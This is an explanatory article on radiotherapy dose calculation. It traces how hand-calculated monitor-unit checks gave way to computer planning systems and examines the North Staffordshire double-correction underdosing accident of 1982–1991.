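# The loss of independent hand calculations as radiotherapy planning was computerised

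## What was a hand calculation of a radiotherapy dose, and what could it check?

Radiotherapy is the treatment of disease, usually cancer, with high-energy radiation. The most common form is external-beam radiotherapy, in which a machine outside the body aims one or more beams at the tumour. About half of all people with cancer need radiotherapy at some point, according to *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, a 2008 guide to preventing errors from the Royal College of Radiologists and four other British bodies. Someone has to work out how long each beam must run to deliver the right dose. Hospital staff once did this by hand, with printed tables and a few multiplications. Computer programs called treatment planning systems took over the work from the 1970s and 1980s, and hand calculation became a second check on the computer and later became rare.

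### Prescribing and delivering a dose

A clinical oncologist, the doctor in charge of the treatment, decides what to irradiate and prescribes a dose in grays (Gy). One gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, and planners often work in hundredths of a gray, or centigrays (cGy). Patients rarely receive the whole dose at once, because healthy tissue tolerates many small doses better than one large one. A typical prescription might be 30 Gy in 10 fractions, or 3 Gy each weekday for two weeks.

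Several other professions turn the prescription into a treatment. Medical physicists measure the beams, keep the data tables and are responsible for the method of calculation. Dosimetrists design the plans. Therapeutic radiographers, called radiation therapists or technologists in many other countries, position the patient and run the machine. The division of work varies between hospitals. In 2015, for instance, radiographers at the Edinburgh Cancer Centre did the hand calculations for simple treatments, according to *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment*, the Scottish Government's report on its investigation of an accident there.

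Most radiotherapy machines are linear accelerators. A meter inside the accelerator measures the radiation as it leaves, in monitor units, and the beam stops when the count reaches the number that staff have set. The count doesn't depend on the patient. The same 200 monitor units give very different doses to a tumour close to the surface and a tumour deep in the pelvis, so the patient receives the correct dose only if staff set the right number. Older cobalt machines hold a radioactive source that gives off radiation continuously, so staff set a treatment time instead of monitor units, but the reasoning is otherwise the same.

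### The calculation

Physicists first measure the machine's output, which is the dose that one monitor unit delivers in a tank of water with a beam of standard size at a standard distance. They usually adjust the accelerator so that this dose is close to 1 cGy. The planner then has to allow for the differences between the patient and the tank.

Depth matters most. Tissue absorbs radiation, so a tumour receives only a fraction of the dose near the surface. The depth dose is that fraction, written as a percentage of the maximum dose. (Lay accounts speak of the dose "at the skin". In an accelerator beam the maximum in fact lies a centimetre or more beneath it.) The source-to-skin distance, or SSD, is the distance from the radiation source to the patient's skin, often 100 cm. Planners sometimes put a wedge-shaped piece of metal in the beam to even out the dose across a sloping part of the body,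 and the wedge factor is the fraction of the radiation that gets through it. With these quantities the general formula is short:

monitor units = prescribed dose at a point ÷ (machine output × depth dose × correction factors)

The corrections can grow into a long list. Chan, Russell and colleagues (2002), in *Comparison of monitor unit calculations performed with a 3D computerized planning system*, set out the version that a Canadian cancer centre used to check its planning computer. They divided the prescribed dose by the product of nine factors:

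| Factor | What it allows for | What it varies with |
|---|---|---|
| Output calibration | Dose per monitor unit in standard conditions | Fixed at 1 cGy |
| Collimator scatter | Change in output as the jaws that shape the beam open or close | Field size |
| Phantom scatter | Radiation scattered within the body | Depth, field size |
| Tissue-phantom ratio | Weakening of the beam on its way to the point | Depth, field size |
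| Tray factor | Absorption in the tray that holds shielding blocks | Nothing |
| Wedge factor | Absorption in the wedge | Depth, field size |
| Off-axis ratio | A point away from the middle of the beam | Distance from the axis |
| Wedge off-axis ratio | A point under a thicker or thinner part of the wedge | Distance from the axis |
| Inverse-square correction | A point nearer or farther than the standard distance | Depth plus SSD |

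Many of the nine factors equal 1 in any given treatment. For a prostate beam, the centre's staff needed little more than the two scatter factors, the tissue-phantom ratio and the tray factor. Chan and colleagues put "hand" in quotation marks because a small in-house program did the multiplying by then, though the tables and formula were still those of the paper method.

In a simple example with a single beam, an oncologist prescribes 20 Gy in 5 fractions to a tumour whose centre is 10 cm deep, and the patient's skin is at the standard distance of 100 cm from the radiation source. The prescription and depth dose in this example come from the Scottish Government report, and the machine output is a round figure.

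1. Each fraction must give the tumour 20 ÷ 5 = 4 Gy, or 400 cGy.
2. The table gives a depth dose of 70% at 10 cm. The maximum dose near the surface must therefore be 400 ÷ 0.70 = 571 cGy.
3. The machine delivers 1 cGy per monitor unit, so the planner sets 571 monitor units.

Real outputs differ slightly from 1 cGy per monitor unit. The Edinburgh accelerator gave 0.983, which would raise the answer from 571 to 581 monitor units. If the plan includes a wedge that lets half the radiation through, the planner also divides by 0.5, which raises the 571 to 1,143. Leaving out the wedge factor would halve the dose to the tumour.

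The figure of 571 monitor units holds only when the skin is 100 cm from the source. Radiation spreads out as it travels, and its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a point twice as far away receives a quarter as much. In the example, the tumour is 110 cm from the source, behind 100 cm of air and 10 cm of tissue. In an isocentric treatment, the machine turns about a point inside the tumour, so staff can deliver beams from several directions without moving the patient. Treating the same patient this way puts the tumour at 100 cm and the skin at 90 cm. The beam still crosses 10 cm of tissue, but each monitor unit now gives the tumour (110 ÷ 100)² = 1.21 times the dose. The correct setting drops to 571 ÷ 1.21 = 472 monitor units, and keeping it at 571 would overdose the tumour by 21%.

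Deciding when to apply this correction takes more care than calculating it. A percentage depth dose already accounts for both absorption in tissue and the extra distance between the surface and the tumour. A tissue-phantom ratio compares doses at one fixed distance from the source, so it leaves out the effect of distance. Whether the correction is needed therefore depends on the table used and the distance at which the physicists calibrated the machine. Chan and colleagues needed it for breast treatments on a cobalt machine at a fixed SSD of 80 cm, but not for isocentric breast treatments on an accelerator. A planning program may also have already applied the correction, and staff who apply it again will give too little radiation, as they did in North Staffordshire, England, from 1982 to 1991.

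### What a second calculation could catch

To check a computer plan, a member of staff took the prescription, looked up the factors, worked out the monitor units and compared the result with the computer's. Small differences were normal because the hand method treats the patient as a simple block of water. At the Canadian centre, the computer's figures were on average 1 to 3% higher. Departments therefore set a tolerance, 2.5% at Edinburgh for example, and investigated any larger difference. A missing wedge factor, a depth read from the wrong row or a wrong distance would usually cause a difference well above the tolerance, but an error of 1 or 2% would pass.

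Errors by a factor of two are easy to make when two beams deliver the dose together. In the Edinburgh case, the oncologist had prescribed 20 Gy (2,000 cGy) to the middle of the neck, 5.5 cm deep, through one beam from each side. The depth dose at 5.5 cm was 82.6%. A planner could count both beams together, 2,000 ÷ (0.826 + 0.826), or give each beam half the dose, 1,000 ÷ 0.826. Either method gives 1,211 cGy near the surface on each side, over the whole course. If the planner forgets to double the percentage in the first method, or to halve the dose in the second, the answer is 2,422 cGy and the patient receives twice the prescribed dose. A checker who uses the other method has a good chance of catching the mistake.

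Experienced staff can also make a rougher check without completing a calculation, because those who have planned many prostate or breast treatments know roughly how many monitor units to expect. The Royal College of Radiologists lists whether the monitor units are "reasonable compared to expectation" as a separate question from whether the calculation is correct. It also advises departments to write down the usual range for common treatments. Planners may learn what to expect by doing hand calculations, though they could also learn it by reading many computer plans.

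A hand calculation gives the dose at only one point. It cannot show whether the rest of the tumour receives enough or whether the spinal cord beside it receives too much, and departments originally wanted planning computers to answer those questions. It also works poorly for awkward anatomy. The Canadian calculations ignored differences in density between tissues such as lung and bone, and for prostate treatments they allowed for the tray that held the shielding blocks but not for the blocks.

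A hand calculation starts from the prescription and the measured depth. If these belong to another patient, or to the left side when the tumour is on the right, the monitor units will still agree with the computer's. Departments need other checks for these errors, and the Royal College of Radiologists lists the patient's identity and the side of treatment as separate items. The calculation also can't detect mistakes made later at the treatment machine. Staff can catch some of them with X-ray images taken with the treatment beam, or with in vivo dosimetry, in which a small detector, usually on the patient's skin, measures the dose during treatment.

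A hand calculation could miss an error in data it shared with the planning system. Chan and colleagues built most of their tables from measurements separate from those that physicists had used to set up the planning system, which is good practice. But they set the basic output to the same value in both calculations. If that value had been wrong, both answers would have been wrong but would still have agreed. A similar error occurred at a British centre that the Royal College of Radiologists does not name. Staff omitted a factor when they worked out the output of a new cobalt source, and 207 patients received doses 25% higher than intended. Recalculating doses from that output could not have revealed the fault, but a second, separate measurement of the source could have. In its guidance, the College asks for such a measurement before a machine is used to treat anyone.

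### What makes a check independent

Professional bodies have long asked for an independent check of the calculated dose. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) still described this check as an important part of quality assurance in its 2021 *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification*. However, a check may be independent in some ways but not in others.

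A check needs at least a second person, but the Edinburgh accident shows how little that can achieve. Two radiographers did the neck calculation separately. Both used the first of the two routes, forgot to double the percentage, and arrived at the same doubled dose. A second person catches a slip of the pen or a misread table, but may well make a mistake at the same step as the first if both learned the same procedure. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore advises that checkers should usually use a different method from the original.

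One of its suggestions is to run the calculation in reverse. In its example, a patient with a chest 22 cm thick is to receive 3 Gy a day from two opposed beams. The forward calculation starts from the 3 Gy and arrives at 189 monitor units. The checker starts from 189 monitor units, works out what dose they would deliver and compares it with 3 Gy, rechecking the data if the difference is above 2%. This is a better check than repeating the forward calculation, but a wrong entry in a depth-dose table will cancel out if both directions use the same table, so the check also needs different data. By 2008 the national standards for cancer services in England required computer plans to be checked by a method independent of the planning computer and of the person who made the plan, using data independent of the computer, with the results agreeing within a set tolerance.

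Those standards did not mention assumptions, which are probably the hardest thing to make independent. Two people using different methods and tables may still share an assumption about what the computer's figure represents, for example that it does not yet include the distance correction. A checker who starts from that figure and repeats only the later steps does not test the assumption. The safeguard is to calculate all the way from the oncologist's prescription in grays to the monitor units, and the Royal College of Radiologists insists that checks cover this whole path.

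Approving a number on a screen is also a weaker check than calculating one, because people looking over a familiar display tend to see what they expect. A checker who writes down their own figure before looking at the computer's avoids much of this problem.

A computer might weaken human checking through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or to stop looking for other evidence. A planner with this bias will assume that the hand calculation is wrong when it disagrees with the computer's, or will not do one at all.

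Deskilling is losing an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. The Royal College of Radiologists warned in 2008 that over-reliance on automated systems tends to impair the expertise of people who no longer use their skills regularly, but it cited no study.

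## How did planning computers displace hand calculation?

Planning a treatment by hand involved two jobs. The monitor unit calculation gave the dose at a single point. Planners also drew a map of the dose across a slice of the body, to see what the tumour and nearby organs would receive from all the beams together. Computers took over the map first, from the 1950s onwards, but staff in many hospitals continued to calculate monitor units separately for decades.

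### Adding up dose charts

Physicists measured each beam in water and drew the result as an isodose chart, on which each line joins points that receive the same dose. A planner drew the patient's outline on tracing paper, laid the chart for each beam over it from the right direction, and added the percentages where the lines crossed. A point that received 60% from a front beam and 40% from each of two side beams received 140% in total. After enough of these sums, the planner could join points with equal totals. If the spinal cord would receive too much, the planner moved a beam and started again.

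The British Institute of Radiology (BIR), in *1950s radiotherapy physics*, calls this "a long and laborious process". The labour limited how many beam arrangements planners could try for each patient. The map was also less exact than it looked, because planners often had to guess where the tumour was. No imaging method of the 1950s could show the pancreas, for example.

### Computers take over the map

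In 1954 K. C. Tsien, a physicist in New York, tried doing the additions on accounting machines. IBM supported the experiment, according to *Computerized Treatment Planning and Inhomogeneities*, an early paper on how dose calculations should allow for differences between tissues. Tsien published the method in August 1955. Punch cards held the dose values for each beam, and the machine added the contributions and plotted the combined dose lines over the patient's outline. A planner could compare several plans in the time one had taken by hand.

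Few hospitals had such a machine. In 1967 Garrett Holt and colleagues at the Memorial Hospital in New York built on Tsien's system to offer a calculation service to other hospitals, which sent data and received results by teletypewriter over ordinary telephone lines. In *Treatment Planning and the Development of Modern External Beam Radiotherapy*, Bortfeld and Orton describe this service and the minicomputers that followed it.

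Two of those minicomputer systems brought planning into the radiotherapy department. Roy Bentley and Jo Milan developed RAD-8 in London. The Institute of Cancer Research, where Bentley worked, describes it as the first computerised planning system in the UK. The Digital Equipment Corporation sold the system, which was built around a PDP-8/E minicomputer with 16K of memory. Bortfeld and Orton call it the first commercial planning system and date it to 1968, which is probably a little early, since Digital launched the PDP-8/E in 1970. The American counterpart was the PC-12, which the Artronix Corporation developed from a machine designed at Washington University in St. Louis. Its users entered the patient's outline with a jointed pointer that recorded distance and angle, and a plotter drew the finished map.

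Expectations of computer planning were high. The British government's Central Office of Information made *Radiation Therapy*, a short film featuring Bentley, apparently in 1967, judging by its reference number. Learning on Screen's catalogue synopsis describes the "computer-linked technique" as "developed to eliminate error". People who used such techniques were more careful. In *Computerized Treatment Planning and Inhomogeneities*, the speaker describes still inserting small radiation detectors into patients' body openings to check the calculated dose, whether a person or a computer had done the calculation.

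Adoption took a long time. A recollection on the BIR's blog dates the change in the National Health Service to the second half of the 1980s, when the first planning computers replaced "pads of tracing paper", although the hospital in North Staffordshire had bought its computer in 1981. There were good reasons to change, because the programs, based on Bentley and Milan's method, followed the patient's outline accurately and quickly and made it realistic for planners to compare different beam arrangements. Tracing and adding disappeared from daily work at this stage, but the monitor unit calculation remained.

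### Where the computer's work ended and the hand calculation began

A map of relative dose might show the tumour receiving 100% and the cord 40%, but staff still had to convert the 100% into grays and then into monitor units to know how long to run the machine. They did this outside the planning system, starting from a number the system had produced.

*On the need for monitor unit calculations* (Starkschall, Steadham and colleagues, 2000) describes one such handover at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The planner entered the dose a beam should deliver at the centre of rotation into COPPERPlan, the hospital's own planning program. The program returned a "beam weight", which was the dose that the same number of monitor units would give near the surface if the beam had no wedge or blocks and the skin lay at the standard distance. The planner then calculated the monitor units for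 that simpler beam.

In the isocentric example from the previous section, the tumour was 10 cm deep and 100 cm from the source, it needed 400 cGy, and the correct setting was 472 monitor units. On a machine that gives 1 cGy per monitor unit, COPPERPlan would return a beam weight of 472 cGy, and the planner would set 472 monitor units. The beam weight already allows for both depth and distance. A planner who didn't know this and divided by the distance correction of 1.21 again would set 390 monitor units and underdose the tumour by 17%.

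This division of labour created a risk that full hand calculation did not have, because a person who does every step knows which corrections the answer includes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the medical use of radioactive sources, recognised the problem in *Quality Management Program* (1991), its guide for hospitals. When staff used a computer's result in a manual calculation, or the reverse, it advised them to take particular care to carry over the correct quantity. It also told them to check the wedge factors and source strength.

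### The planning system produces the monitor units

A planning program can calculate monitor units itself once physicists have calibrated its doses against measurements. For Pinnacle, a commercial system that the Houston centre also used, physicists measured the dose per monitor unit at a reference depth for a series of square beams and scaled the program's output to match. The program could then calculate monitor units by dividing the prescribed dose by its own value for dose per monitor unit.

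Hospitals switched at different times. Starkschall and colleagues wrote in 2000 that staff often still determined monitor units outside the planning system, so physicists testing the system often overlooked its own monitor unit calculation. A sample audit report from IROC Houston, an American body that inspects the accuracy of radiotherapy departments, similarly describes a hospital that had Pinnacle but used it for relative dose maps. Staff working outside the system may have used small calculation programs, which already existed, instead of pencil and paper, but these programs used the same tables and factors method.

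During this period, staff could use either calculation to check the other. Starkschall and colleagues suggested using the planning system's monitor units to check those calculated separately. As departments came to use the system's figure to treat patients, the hand calculation became the check on it.

This change made the hand calculation much easier to drop, even though staff might do exactly the same sums. When it was the only source of the monitor units, no patient could start treatment without it. Once the computer supplied the number, treatment could go ahead with the check late or missing. For courses of more than three fractions, the NRC's 1991 guide allowed staff to check the dose calculation up to three working days after the first fraction. For shorter courses they had to check beforehand, except in an emergency.

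The tables were still useful for checking the software. At Houston, Starkschall and colleagues compared the monitor units from both planning systems with hand-style calculations from measured tables, for dozens of beams of different sizes, distances and wedges. COPPERPlan was wrong by up to 2.5% when the skin was not at 100 cm, because it handled the spreading of the beam incorrectly. Pinnacle was wrong by up to 5% for beams with steep wedges.

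The Pinnacle fault appeared when the team ran the same beams again in reverse order and got different monitor units. To save time, the program calculated an average over the beam's energies for the first beam in a plan and reused it for every other beam of the same nominal energy. A thick wedge changes the mix of energies, so a wedged beam that came after an open one received the wrong average. The manufacturer found the cause within a week of hearing about the fault, and corrected it. Most commissioning then consisted of comparing relative dose maps, which would have missed both faults.

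Three-dimensional planning made the comparison harder to interpret. The first three-dimensional programs date from the 1960s and early 1970s, but they were of little use until the CT scanner, introduced in 1972, gave hospitals detailed images of the inside of the body. Bortfeld and Orton describe how systems built by universities and hospitals for their own use spread through the 1970s and 1980s. In 1984 the US National Cancer Institute set up a group of four institutions to evaluate the technique. Commercial systems such as Pinnacle then brought three-dimensional planning to ordinary departments.

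Planners could now see the dose throughout an organ and summarise it in a dose-volume histogram, a graph of how much of the organ receives at least a given dose. The program also modelled the patient from the scan, while the hand formula still assumed a block of water. When the two answers differed by 3 or 4%, the program might be wrong, or it might be correctly allowing for lung or bone, so a checker had more reason than before to believe the computer.

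### Could staff check the inputs instead of recalculating?

American regulators knew of calculation errors well before they made a rule about them. In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission circulated *Therapy Misadministrations to Patients Undergoing Cobalt-60 Teletherapy Treatments*, a notice about two cases in which hospitals had unclear procedures for checking dose calculations or staff did not follow them. In 1988 another notice, *Teletherapy Events*, described a hospital that had replaced the source in its cobalt machine but had not fully updated its planning computer.

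Its quality management rule, which followed in the early 1990s, required hospitals to have procedures ensuring that plans and the related calculations matched the doctor's written prescription. The accompanying 1991 guide gave the details, but hospitals could satisfy the rule in other ways. The rule applied only to radioactive sources, such as those in cobalt machines and implants, and not to linear accelerators.

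For external beams from cobalt machines, the NRC wanted a second person to check the calculation wherever possible. What that person had to do depended on how the first person had worked:

| Original calculation | Check that the NRC suggested |
|---|---|
| By hand | Look for arithmetic errors, and for wrong or missing data from the prescription, plan, tables and graphs |
| By computer | Read the printout to confirm that the data for the patient were correct, such as outline, depth, treatment distance, field size and wedges |
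| By computer, as the alternative | Calculate the dose by hand at one key point and compare it with the computer's |

The NRC accepted a check of the inputs in place of recalculation, so a hospital could follow its guidance in full and never do a hand calculation on a computer plan. For treatment with a high-dose-rate source placed inside the body, the guidance suggested reading the printout and checking that staff had transferred the results correctly to the treatment machine, and it didn't mention a manual calculation.

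It is sensible to read the printout instead of recalculating by hand, because it takes much less time and the answer must be correct if the program and the patient's data are correct. This argument depends on someone having tested the program properly. The NRC therefore told hospitals to test every planning program before first use and again after replacing the source, comparing its results with measurements of the beam. In a 1994 letter, the NRC told one hospital that its procedures for implanted sources should include both testing the programs and checking the calculations they produced.

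Input checks are weakest when the fault lies in the program or its stored data. In the Pinnacle case, the monitor units could be wrong by 5% even when every input was right, and a test that happened to run the beams in an order that avoided the fault would have passed. In the case from the 1988 notice, the computer's figure for the source was wrong, not the patient's data. A hand calculation using a fresh value for the source's output would probably have exposed either error, although a 5% difference might fall within a wide tolerance.

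In 1997, the NRC's staff reviewed four years of experience with the rule and concluded that hospitals could have prevented many of the errors by double-checking the data entry and the calculations, or by comparing the dose with the written prescription just before giving it. They saw no need for a more extensive rule. Their conclusion is about whether hospitals checked at all, so it does not settle whether checking the inputs was enough.

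Physicists' own standards were stricter than the regulator's. In its 1994 general quality assurance report, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommended an independent calculation of the dose at a point for computer plans. The report covered accelerators as well as cobalt machines, but it was professional advice, not law. In 2000, Starkschall and colleagues wrote that good clinical practice requires an independent check of monitor units, a statement they could expect readers to take for granted.

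It's unclear whether Britain had any national rule in the 1980s or early 1990s on how hospitals should check a computer's calculation, and practice may have varied between physics departments. By 2008, England had standards for independent checks that went well beyond what the NRC had accepted in 1991.

### Treatments too complicated for the formula

The hand check survived three-dimensional planning because each beam still had one shape, which the formula could handle. With intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), this was no longer true. In IMRT the radiation is deliberately uneven across each beam, so that several beams together can fit the dose closely around a tumour and spare an organ next to it. A multileaf collimator, a set of thin metal leaves that slide in and out of the beam, produces the unevenness, either by forming a series of small shapes one after another or by moving the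 leaves while the beam is on.

Planning such a treatment reverses the usual order of work, in which the planner chooses the beams and their monitor units and then looks at the resulting dose. In 1988 Anders Brahme's team in Stockholm developed inverse planning, in which the planner specifies the dose and the program searches for beam shapes, intensities and monitor units that come close to it. No exact solution exists, so the program finds the best compromise it can. Bortfeld and Orton report that doctors in Houston treated the first patient with IMRT in 1994, and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York followed with moving leaves in 1995.

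The hand formula uses one field size, one depth and one set of factors. In an IMRT beam, a point in the tumour may be exposed to the open beam for a quarter of the monitor units and sit behind a leaf for the rest, while still receiving scattered radiation and some leakage. A checker would have to calculate each shape separately, so ten beams of ten shapes each would need a hundred calculations. Many of these would be for small, irregular openings that the tables don't cover, and when the leaves move continuously there are no separate shapes to calculate. From 2007, volumetric modulated arc therapy also kept the machine rotating around the patient during treatment. It became popular partly because IMRT with fixed beams could take 20 minutes or more to deliver.

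Staff also lost some of their ability to judge whether a monitor unit total was plausible. In IMRT the total also depends on how much of the time the leaves block the beam, and two acceptable plans for the same patient can need quite different totals.

Starkschall and colleagues noted in 2000 that, for treatments with moving leaves, the planning system might be the only source of monitor units. Departments that wanted a second calculation needed another program to do it. Some, like the Canadian centre described by Chan and colleagues, already had a small program for the traditional factors. Physicists elsewhere wrote similar programs and extended them to newer techniques. Companies sold more elaborate versions, and the physicists' association now has a separate report on using such software to verify IMRT.

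Staff using secondary calculation software typically transfer the plan to a second program and read off the difference between the two results. This takes far less time than a hand calculation and works for plans that no one could calculate by hand. Staff also no longer need to look up a depth dose or decide whether a distance correction applies.

### Where staff still calculate by hand

Manual calculation remains practical for treatments with one or two plain beams. The Scottish Government, in its report on the 2015 Edinburgh accident, described it as an option for less complex treatments, with a different method used for the check.

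Hand calculation is most common in kilovoltage treatment, which uses low-energy X-rays that do not penetrate far, mainly to treat skin cancers. The machine has a set of fixed applicators, tubes that define the size of the beam and its distance from the skin, so the calculation needs only a few factors from a table. *A review of kilovoltage radiotherapy treatment in the United Kingdom* (Palmer, Brimelow and colleagues, 2025) surveyed all 68 British radiotherapy physics departments between January and April 2024. Of the 62 that replied (91%), 43 had kilovoltage machines, though not all 43 answered the questions about calculation.

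In kilovoltage radiotherapy too, the share of centres using software to calculate monitor units rose, from 36% in a survey published in 2016 to 50% in a later one. Just over half still worked mainly by hand from tables, and in about two-thirds of centres treatment radiographers did the first calculation. But kilovoltage work is a small part of radiotherapy, so most staff who plan treatments would get little practice at hand calculation from it. At the median centre, the number of patients treated this way was only 3% of the number treated with high-energy beams, and some centres treated fewer than ten a year.

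Every centre did a second calculation, and a quarter did a third. Only half used a different method for the second, for example by checking a calculation from tables with a planning program. Palmer and colleagues recommend that all centres use two independent methods, and they regard calculation software as desirable.

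## What went wrong at North Staffordshire, and was a check really lost?

In 1982, the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in Stoke-on-Trent moved from hand calculation to a planning computer. Staff still finished the computer's calculations by hand, and they were wrong about which corrections it had already made. Nobody noticed until 1991, and over those nine years about a thousand cancer patients received less radiation than their doctors had prescribed. Because the accident began with the move to a computer, it is an obvious test of the idea that planning computers took away a safeguard.

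### A correction that stopped being right

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes lessons from radiation accidents, sets out the sequence of events in *Accident prevention through treatment planning*. Until 1982 the hospital calculated doses by hand and treated most patients with the skin at the standard distance of 100 cm from the source. This distance suits hand calculation because the tables apply as printed, but radiographers have to reposition the patient for each beam to bring the skin back to 100 cm.

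Isocentric treatment saves them that work but makes the calculation harder. A tumour might lie 8 cm from the skin at the front of the body and 16 cm from it at the side. The skin is then 92 cm from the source for one beam and 84 cm for the other, so each beam needs its own distance correction. The IAEA describes these calculations as cumbersome to do by hand, and the hospital rarely used isocentric treatment.

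When it did, the radiographers (the IAEA calls them technologists) worked out a correction factor from the actual source-to-skin distance, as they did for any other treatment away from 100 cm. They were right to do so, because the standard tables assumed skin at 100 cm, and a patient whose skin lay at 90 cm would otherwise have received about a fifth too much dose. But nobody had written the procedure down.

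The hospital bought a treatment planning system in 1981 and, after some preliminary testing, brought it into clinical use in the autumn of 1982. The system made isocentric calculations much simpler, which was one reason the hospital began to use the technique more often. When the first isocentric plan was ready, the radiographers assumed that it needed the usual correction for skin closer than 100 cm, and a hospital physicist approved this. The system had already correctly allowed for the distance, so from then on staff made the correction a second time for every such patient.

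The radiographers kept applying a correction that had protected patients when the numbers came from a table that assumed a distance of 100 cm. They had not forgotten a step or made an arithmetic error, but the numbers now came from a program that used the true distance.

Accounts differ on how the misunderstanding arose. In the IAEA's version, the radiographers made an assumption and a physicist agreed with it. Sir Liam Donaldson, then England's Chief Medical Officer, wrote in his annual report for 2006 that staff "were informed" that the computer did not make the adjustment, according to Digital Health's *CMO flags up issues with computerised radiotherapy* (2007). Both accounts could be true if the radiographers raised the question and the physicist's approval was the wrong information they were given. In that case, someone asked whether the old correction still applied, and the hospital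 relied on judgement when a measurement would have given the answer.

### How far the doses fell short

A simplified calculation shows the size of the error. Suppose that the staff's correction factor was the square of the skin distance divided by 100 cm, which fits the IAEA's description of a factor based on the actual distance. The planning system has already produced the right setting, so applying the factor again reduces the dose in the same proportion:

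dose delivered ≈ (SSD ÷ 100)² × dose prescribed

In the earlier isocentric example, with a tumour 10 cm deep that needs 400 cGy, the correct setting was 472 monitor units. Multiplying by 0.90², or 0.81, reduces this to 382. The tumour then receives 324 cGy, 19% too little.

Staff may instead have divided by 1.21, the factor used in the earlier examples, which is based on distances to the tumour rather than to the skin. The shortfall would then be 17%. The IAEA does not give the hospital's formula, so the table shows both results.

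| Depth of tumour | Skin distance | Shortfall, correction based on the skin | Shortfall, correction based on the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 97.5 cm | 5% | 5% |
| 5 cm | 95 cm | 10% | 9% |
| 10 cm | 90 cm | 19% | 17% |
| 15 cm | 85 cm | 28% | 24% |
| 19.5 cm | 80.5 cm | 35% | 30% |

The figures agree with a rule of thumb in *Errors in radiation oncology*, which puts the change in dose at about 2% for each centimetre of distance on a machine of this size. They also agree with the doses the hospital's patients received, which the IAEA reports were 5 to 35% below those prescribed. A shortfall of 35% corresponds to a tumour nearly 20 cm from the skin, about the distance a beam from the side travels to reach the middle of a large patient's pelvis. The double correction is therefore enough to explain the reported range without a second fault.

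Few patients would have matched a row of the table exactly, because each beam in a plan had its own shortfall. Suppose a front beam should give a tumour 160 cGy at a depth of 10 cm, and two side beams should each give it 120 cGy at a depth of 17 cm. After the second correction, the front beam gives 130 cGy and each side beam gives 83 cGy. The total is about 295 cGy instead of 400 cGy, a shortfall of 26%. The front beam's share also rises from 40% to 44%, which slightly changes the dose pattern the planner designed.

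Many patients had isocentric treatment for only part of their course. If staff gave a quarter of the course isocentrically to a tumour 10 cm deep, and the rest with the skin at 100 cm, the total dose was about 5% too low. A small underdose could therefore mean either that the tumour was shallow or that little of the course was isocentric.

The extra correction made no difference for patients with the skin at exactly 100 cm, because the factor (100 ÷ 100)² equals 1. At longer distances, it would have increased the dose. The IAEA writes that staff applied the correction twice at any non-standard distance, yet it reports only doses that were too low. Presumably, treatments at longer distances were rare, or staff calculated them without the planning system.

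### Did staff correct by hand, or had someone programmed it in?

Newspapers gave a different account of where the second correction was made. According to The Independent's *Physicist in cancer error is reinstated* (1992), someone programmed a distance factor into the system's computer without realising that the computer already allowed for distance. Other news reports went further and described a faulty machine. *Computer error blamed for cancer deaths* (1993), an Associated Press report in The Roanoke Times, attributed the accident to errors in a computer program. Ceefax, the BBC's teletext service, referred to a "wrongly-programmed machine" in *MP demands radiotherapy reforms* (1994).

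In most technical accounts, the second correction was made outside the computer. The IAEA writes that the radiographers continued to apply it. *Accident prevention in radiotherapy* states explicitly that the people calculating treatment time applied the additional factor manually. The Chief Medical Officer also described an unnecessary manual adjustment. The first two accounts resemble each other closely, and all three may go back to the same inquiries, so they are not three independent sources. *Safer radiotherapy*, Public Health England's review of reported radiotherapy errors, is less clear about where the correction was made, because it refers to the reapplication of a correction factor "within a new planning system".

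The manual version is more likely. It explains where the correction came from, since staff had made it by hand before 1982, and the technical writers had more reason than a news reporter to care about the difference. The press version might be a garbled form of the same facts. A reporter who heard that the computer already contained the correction, and that someone had added it unnecessarily, could easily have attributed both corrections to the computer. Both versions could even be true if staff used a small separate program to work out the monitor units, as some departments did, although none of these accounts mentions one.

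The way the error was discovered doesn't quite settle the matter. In 1991 the hospital installed a new planning system, and staff found a discrepancy between its plans and those from the old one. If the old system was right, its own figures should have agreed with the new system's, so the discrepancy must have appeared in the final settings, after staff had made their correction. A factor programmed into the old computer would have produced a disagreement more directly. However, the IAEA reports that the investigation found the original system already contained the correction, and it describes that correction as the proper one.

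On either version, the planning system's own treatment of distance was sound, and people added a correction that it did not need. Headlines about computer error therefore pointed readers to the wrong part of the process. The first reaction in Parliament also focused on the equipment. In February 1992 Mark Fisher, the MP for Stoke-on-Trent Central, put down a motion, *Cancer Treatment In North Staffs* (1992), asking, among other things, whether other health authorities "with similar equipment" had had comparable problems. Thirty-five other MPs signed it. The mistake lay in correcting a figure that needed no correction, so staff with quite different equipment could have made it, and staff with the same equipment would have avoided it if they used the system's figures as they stood.

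### Three investigations

The Independent dates the discovery to December 1991. The hospital made it public in February 1992, when two of its consultants wrote to the surviving patients. Three separate investigations were under way by the middle of March, according to a written answer in Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament:

- The Department of Health assigned an inspector, whose powers came from the 1988 regulations on protecting patients from medical radiation, to look into the circumstances and any wider lessons.
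- North Staffordshire Health Authority appointed two cancer specialists from other hospitals, Dr Ash of Cookridge Hospital in Leeds and Dr Bates of St Thomas' Hospital in London, to review every patient's case.
- West Midlands Regional Health Authority set up an independent inquiry under Sir Peter Baldwin into how the accident had happened.

An independent inquiry, evidently Baldwin's, had reported by September 1992. According to The Independent, the inquiry attributed the mistake to an "error of professional judgement" and singled out the hospital's principal radiotherapy physicist. The newspaper reported that the physicist who made the mistake in 1982 also discovered it nine years later, and that the hospital reinstated her. The inquiry made 11 recommendations to prevent a repetition, and the hospital's general manager announced that the hospital had already introduced most of them.

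The newspaper did not list the recommendations, but they may have resembled the lessons the IAEA later drew. The IAEA advised hospitals to train staff on the equipment and make sure they understand the operating procedures, to commission planning equipment completely before first use, to check each patient's treatment time independently, and to audit the results of treatment. Public Health England names a lack of procedures for accepting a new planning system as a cause of the accident.

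The solicitor leading the claims for the patients' families complained that the inquiry's report contained too little about how the error arose, how staff found it, and above all why finding it took nine years. The complaint is serious because anyone can misunderstand new equipment, and a verdict on one person's judgement in 1982 does not explain why the department's routines failed to expose the misunderstanding in the following years.

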